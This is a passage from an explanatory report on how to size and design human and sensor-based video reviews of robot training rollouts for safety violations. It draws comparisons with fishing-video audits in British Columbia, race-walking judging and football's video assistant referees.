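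The same reasoning determines how large an audit needs to be. In the previous section's example, a filter left 900 rollouts unflagged, and reviewers who audited 300 of them found two violations, which suggested six in total. Even if the reviewers caught every violation in the rollouts they watched, the total could plausibly be anywhere from two to 18. If they caught only 70%, the estimate rises from six to about 8.6 (6 / 0.7).

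Suppose instead that the audit finds nothing. If K violations remain among the unflagged rollouts, and auditors watch a share f of those rollouts,

chance that the audit finds none of them ≈ (1 − f × h)ᴷ

If reviewers audit 300 of the 900 rollouts and have a 70% chance of catching each violation in them, an audit that finds no violations rules out 12 or more remaining violations at the 95% level. To rule out five or more, they would have to audit 580. An audit small enough to finish in an afternoon will detect a filter that has stopped working, but it can't show that the filter misses almost nothing.

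### Combining several reviewers' verdicts

When several people review the same rollout, the laboratory needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can flag the rollout if any reviewer flags it, if a majority does, or if the number of flags reaches another fixed threshold, called a quorum. The table compares these rules for three reviewers who each have reviewer A's hit rate of 70% and false alarm rate of 10%. It also includes a harder kind of violation that each reviewer catches 20% of the time.

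| Rule | Ordinary violations caught | Hard violations caught | Safe rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Any of three | 97% | 49% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 1% | 0.1% |

Compared with a single reviewer, a majority vote catches more ordinary violations and raises far fewer false alarms, but it catches only half as many hard violations. Voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common, and most reviewers mark hard violations as safe.

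The any-reviewer rule is therefore better for subtle violations. It would flag 266 of the laboratory's 980 safe rollouts, compared with 27 under a majority vote, and rewatching those 266 would take more than four hours. The person rewatching them should check the moment each reviewer flagged, because dismissing a touch that only one reviewer noticed would have the same effect as a majority vote.

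Race walking uses a quorum, in which three red cards from a panel of eight judges can disqualify an athlete. If each judge has a 3/8 chance of seeing a fault, roughly the highest detection rate in the race-walking study for flights of 40 to 45 milliseconds, at least three of the eight see it 63% of the time. If each has a 1/8 chance, roughly the highest rate for flights under 33 milliseconds, that falls to 7%. For flights of 60 milliseconds or more, a quorum is almost certain.

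Requiring a quorum makes the panel lenient toward brief faults and consistent about obvious ones. That suits a sport whose rule covers only visible loss of contact, and it protects athletes from one judge's mistake. If the same eight people reviewed the vase rollouts and any single flag counted, they would catch 66% of the violations that each reviewer had a 1/8 chance of seeing. If each reviewer also wrongly flagged 10% of safe rollouts, the panel would flag 57% of them.

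These calculations assume that reviewers miss violations independently. If every reviewer misses the same six of 20 contacts because the arm hides them, three reviewers will catch 14 (70%) rather than the 97% in the table, and 30 reviewers will catch no more than three do.

A test on fishing video suggests that adding reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In *Detecting seabird captures via video observation*, researchers attached known numbers of dummy seabirds to fishing lines and had people look for them in footage of the lines being hauled in. The main reviewer detected 88.7% of the dummies and all reviewers together detected 94.3%, which is consistent with 47 and 50 out of 53. Two reviewers as good as the main one, making unrelated mistakes, should have found about 52.

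With so few misses, chance could explain the gap, and the extra reviewers may not have watched all the footage. But the study also reports that spray reduced visibility, which would affect everyone who watched. The laboratory can look for the same pattern in its planted clips. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the clips and their misses are unrelated, about 9% of the clips should be missed by both. A much higher share means they have the same blind spots.

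### Auditing fishing logbooks in British Columbia

British Columbia's groundfish fishery has used a 10% video audit since April 2006. Boats that fish with hooks or traps carry cameras that record every haul, and the skipper keeps a logbook of how many fish of each species come up. After each trip, reviewers watch a random 10% of the hauls, with a minimum of one, and count the fish themselves.

*Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) explains that the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip if its counts match the video closely enough. If they don't, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the video and take a human observer on the next trip. Independent contractors also count certain species when the boat unloads, which can reveal fish that the crew logged and then threw away.

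Stanley and colleagues tested the system on yelloweye rockfish, a species whose conservation status worried managers. They multiplied the average catch in the reviewed hauls by the total number of hauls and compared the result with the official totals for the year to March 2009. The totals matched closely overall, although the video estimate was 13% lower for boats fishing for halibut. The 95% limits were about 30% above and below the video estimates.

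That margin allows some cheating. Stanley and colleagues point out that a skipper could leave 5% of the fish out of the logbook, dump another 5% before unloading, and still pass both checks. If every skipper did so, the true catch would exceed the reported catch by 10% or more, and the video estimate would be too imprecise to reveal the difference. Fishers who helped design the system thought this unlikely, because they already found it hard to log their catch accurately enough to pass.

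In *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species*, Gravelle (2015) repeated the comparison for four other species and concluded that the system provided good information in most cases. Stanley, who worked for the fisheries department, supervised Gravelle's thesis, so neither test came from outside the program.

Gravelle also checked whether the reviewed hauls were a representative sample. In the 2011/12 season, reviewers rejected 104 of the hauls they selected, roughly one in 20, for reasons such as poor images, and replaced each with another haul from the same trip. If skippers could deliberately spoil footage, this practice would leave out the hauls that most needed review. Gravelle judged the sample representative, but found that 28 of 1,028 trips had no video counts in the government's database. Equipment failure explained only six of those gaps. The rest may have come from failed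 uploads or accidental deletion.

The conservation group Pacific Wild is more critical of monitoring in the neighboring trawl fishery, where cameras replaced human observers in 2020. Its *Fisheries Failure* cites an enforcement report on the 2022/23 season, when one vessel made a whole trip without a working camera and two others had only two of the three cameras they needed. *Fisheries Failure* also reports that the contractor usually deletes footage after about a month. A robotics laboratory that deleted its videos that soon would be unable to re-code old rollouts if it discovered that a reviewer's standard had drifted.

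A laboratory could copy the basic design, using the first reviewer's verdicts in place of the logbook. A second reviewer would judge a random 10% of the rollouts without seeing those verdicts. If the second reviewer found a violation that the first had missed, the laboratory would have the whole batch reviewed again. If the first reviewer missed six violations and the second detects 70% of the violations in the rollouts they watch, the audit would have only a 35% chance of finding at least one missed violation.

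The fishery can manage with a small sample partly because the audit affects how skippers behave. They don't know which haul reviewers will choose, and failing the audit is expensive. A robot that has finished training won't become more careful because its rollouts might be reviewed. Reviewers might become more careful if their own work could be checked, although the random checks in Taplin and Reid's experiment made no significant difference to students who faced no penalty.

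The fishery's tolerances are also too loose for safety. In the scoring table that Gravelle reproduces, a logbook that differs from the video by one to three fish still scores nine out of ten when the count is below 30. One fish hardly matters to a quota, but a safety audit has to find even a single missed collision.

One of the fishery's rules would transfer well. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program* says that crews must hold each fish they release in front of a measuring board, in clear view of the camera. A robot could likewise finish every run by moving its arm aside to give the camera a clear view of the vase.

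### Why rare events need more review

Pierre, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *How much is enough?*, built a simulation tool to find out how much fishing video reviewers need to watch. The required share rose as catches became less frequent, sharply so for rarely caught species. They conclude that a reduced review rate doesn't work for monitoring those species.

A standard sampling formula shows why. If a batch contains K violations and reviewers watch a random share r of it, the typical error in their estimate of K, as a fraction of K, is

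relative error = √[(1 − r × h) ÷ (r × h × K)]

For a typical error of 30% and a hit rate of 70%, the formula gives these shares:

| Violations in 1,000 rollouts | Share that reviewers must watch |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 5 | 99% |

A 10% sample is therefore large enough for violations that happen in one rollout in five, but far too small for the laboratory's 20. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends randomly reviewing at least 20% of fishing activity, which would also be too little here.

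Reviewers can watch less if they know where violations are likely. Suppose the position log shows that the gap was under 8 cm in 200 of the 1,000 rollouts, and all 20 violations are among them. Prevalence in that group is 10%, so 42 random viewings from it give a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, compared with 213 from the whole batch. EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* describes a similar approach. Reviewers check at least 10% of each boat's fishing, but in one fishery they check for protected species in all footage from areas important to sea lions.

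However, Pierre and colleagues found that dividing a fishery into groups barely reduced the review needed for rare events that could happen almost anywhere. This kind of targeting may likewise help less with unstable objects, which a robot might leave anywhere on the table, than with breaches of the 5 cm rule, which happen only near the vase. Pierre and colleagues recommend keeping some random review outside the high-priority groups so that reviewers can notice changes. In the laboratory, this could help reviewers notice when a new policy starts causing trouble where the old one never did.

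### What football's video assistants leave uncorrected

Football's video assistant referees review decisions that another person has already made. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020) covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which the assistants checked 9,732 incidents. Half of the checks took 22 seconds or less. The checks led to 795 formal reviews, and the accuracy of decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, reducing the error rate by almost four-fifths.

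That is strong evidence that a second look at video helps, though the remaining 1.7% depends on what counts as an error.

Under IFAB's protocol for video assistant referees, a referee's decision on a foul stands unless the video shows a "clear and obvious error". In the English Premier League, a panel of three former players or coaches, one league representative and one refereeing representative later judges the important incidents. According to the Premier League, the members first vote on whether the referee was right. If they decide the referee was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear enough for the video assistant to intervene.

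BBC Sport published the panel's results for the 2025–26 season. Video review changed 105 decisions, three of them wrongly. The panel also found 20 errors that the assistants should have acted on but didn't, and two cases in which a referee looked at the replay and wrongly kept the original decision. Another 29 refereeing errors fell below the "clear and obvious" threshold.

These add up to about 153 reviewable referee errors, of which video review corrected 102, or 67%. Excluding the 29 below the threshold raises the share to 82%. In signal detection terms, the league has chosen a strict criterion, which produced only three wrong interventions but left 29 known errors uncorrected by design.

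The count of missed errors also depends on how the panel combines votes. A simple majority decides, and the members split three to two on eight of the 20 missed interventions. The count would fall to 12 if the league required four votes out of five, and to five if it required unanimity.

In the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026), the panel judged six of 27 on-field decisions wrong. Video review corrected two, both about position: an offside and a foul just outside the penalty area. It left two disputed fouls uncorrected because the errors weren't clear and obvious. It also missed a third foul that the panel unanimously considered a clear error, and the rules didn't allow a review of the sixth decision.

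If a second reviewer overturned only clear mistakes, errors about doubtful touches and narrow gaps would go uncorrected. Football has reason to protect the referee's call because frequent reviews interrupt the match, but a laboratory has no such reason to protect a "safe" verdict. Any remaining doubt should therefore lead to a check of the logs.

### Three protocols for the vase

We can use the 1,000 one-minute rollouts to compare three complete protocols. We assume that, of the 20 violations, eight are obvious and stay visible for at least half a second, six are 40-millisecond contacts in clear view, and six are contacts hidden behind the arm. Neither the brief nor the hidden contacts move the vase.

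1. **One fast pass.** One person watches everything once at four times normal speed.
2. **Two real-time passes.** Two people separately watch everything at normal speed, and a flag from either one counts.
3. **Flags and an audit.** A force sensor, a position log and a vision-language model flag suspect rollouts. A reviewer spends four minutes on each, checking only the vase rules, with the logs open and slow motion near the vase. Reviewers also watch 200 random unflagged rollouts at normal speed, and the laboratory mixes 50 planted clips into the flagged queue.

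In the third protocol, a contact counts as caught if the reviewer labels it a violation or "possible". All the rates in this table are assumptions:

| Kind of rollout | Fast pass: flagged | Each real-time pass: flagged | Sensors and model: flagged | Reviewer of flagged rollouts: flag kept | Audit: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious violation | 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Brief contact in view | 5% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
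| Hidden contact | 0% | 0% | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| Safe | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Two of these rates have some support from other fields. The 80% for the fast pass is close to the share of discarded fish that reviewers counted at that speed, and the 20% for brief contacts is close to the race-walking result. The zeros follow from the definition of a hidden contact. The other rates are guesses, which a laboratory should replace with its own results from planted clips.

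With these assumptions, the protocols would produce the following averages:

| Result | One fast pass | Two real-time passes | Flags and an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations caught (of 8) | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Brief contacts in view caught (of 6) | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Hidden contacts caught (of 6) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| All violations caught (of 20) | 6.7 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| False alarms | 49 | 96 | 30 |
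| Reviewer hours | 4 | 33 | 14 |

The hours exclude a final check of the flags, which would take at most two hours per protocol at one minute per rollout. They also exclude installing sensors, writing rules and staging clips, which together could easily take more time than is saved on the first batch.

The two real-time passes catch the largest number of obvious violations, but take eight times as long as the fast pass. That number also depends on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If they always missed the same violations, they would catch 8.4 together, the same as one reviewer alone.

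The third protocol does better overall because its sensors detect contacts that reviewers can't see. If the sensors flagged none of the brief and hidden contacts, it would catch 7.3 violations instead of 15.7, fewer than the two real-time passes. This could easily happen if, for example, the laboratory used SafeManip's one-second contact tolerance. The third protocol catches as many violations as the two passes when its sensors flag about 27% of these contacts. Before relying on it, the laboratory should therefore tap the vase lightly a few dozen times and count how many taps the monitor reports.

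The choice of protocol also depends on the mix of violations. If 17 or more of the 20 violations were obvious, and the rest were split evenly between brief and hidden contacts, the two real-time passes would catch slightly more than the third protocol. A laboratory may not need force sensors if its robot's only violations are obvious ones, such as knocking things over in plain view.

Other assumptions affect the review time and the number of false alarms. If the sensors and the model flagged more than 400 rollouts instead of about 115, the third protocol would take longer than two real-time passes. If reviewers kept every false flag instead of one in five, the protocol would raise 108 false alarms, more than either alternative.

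The audit and the planted clips are there to measure the protocol. The audit adds only about 0.2 violations to the third protocol's total, and the planted clips add none. On average, about three violations remain among the unflagged rollouts, but about four times in five the audit would find none of them. Even when violations are obvious, an audit of this size that finds none can rule out only 14 or more remaining violations. The planted clips take over three hours, but without them the laboratory would have no hit rate for any of the formulas above.
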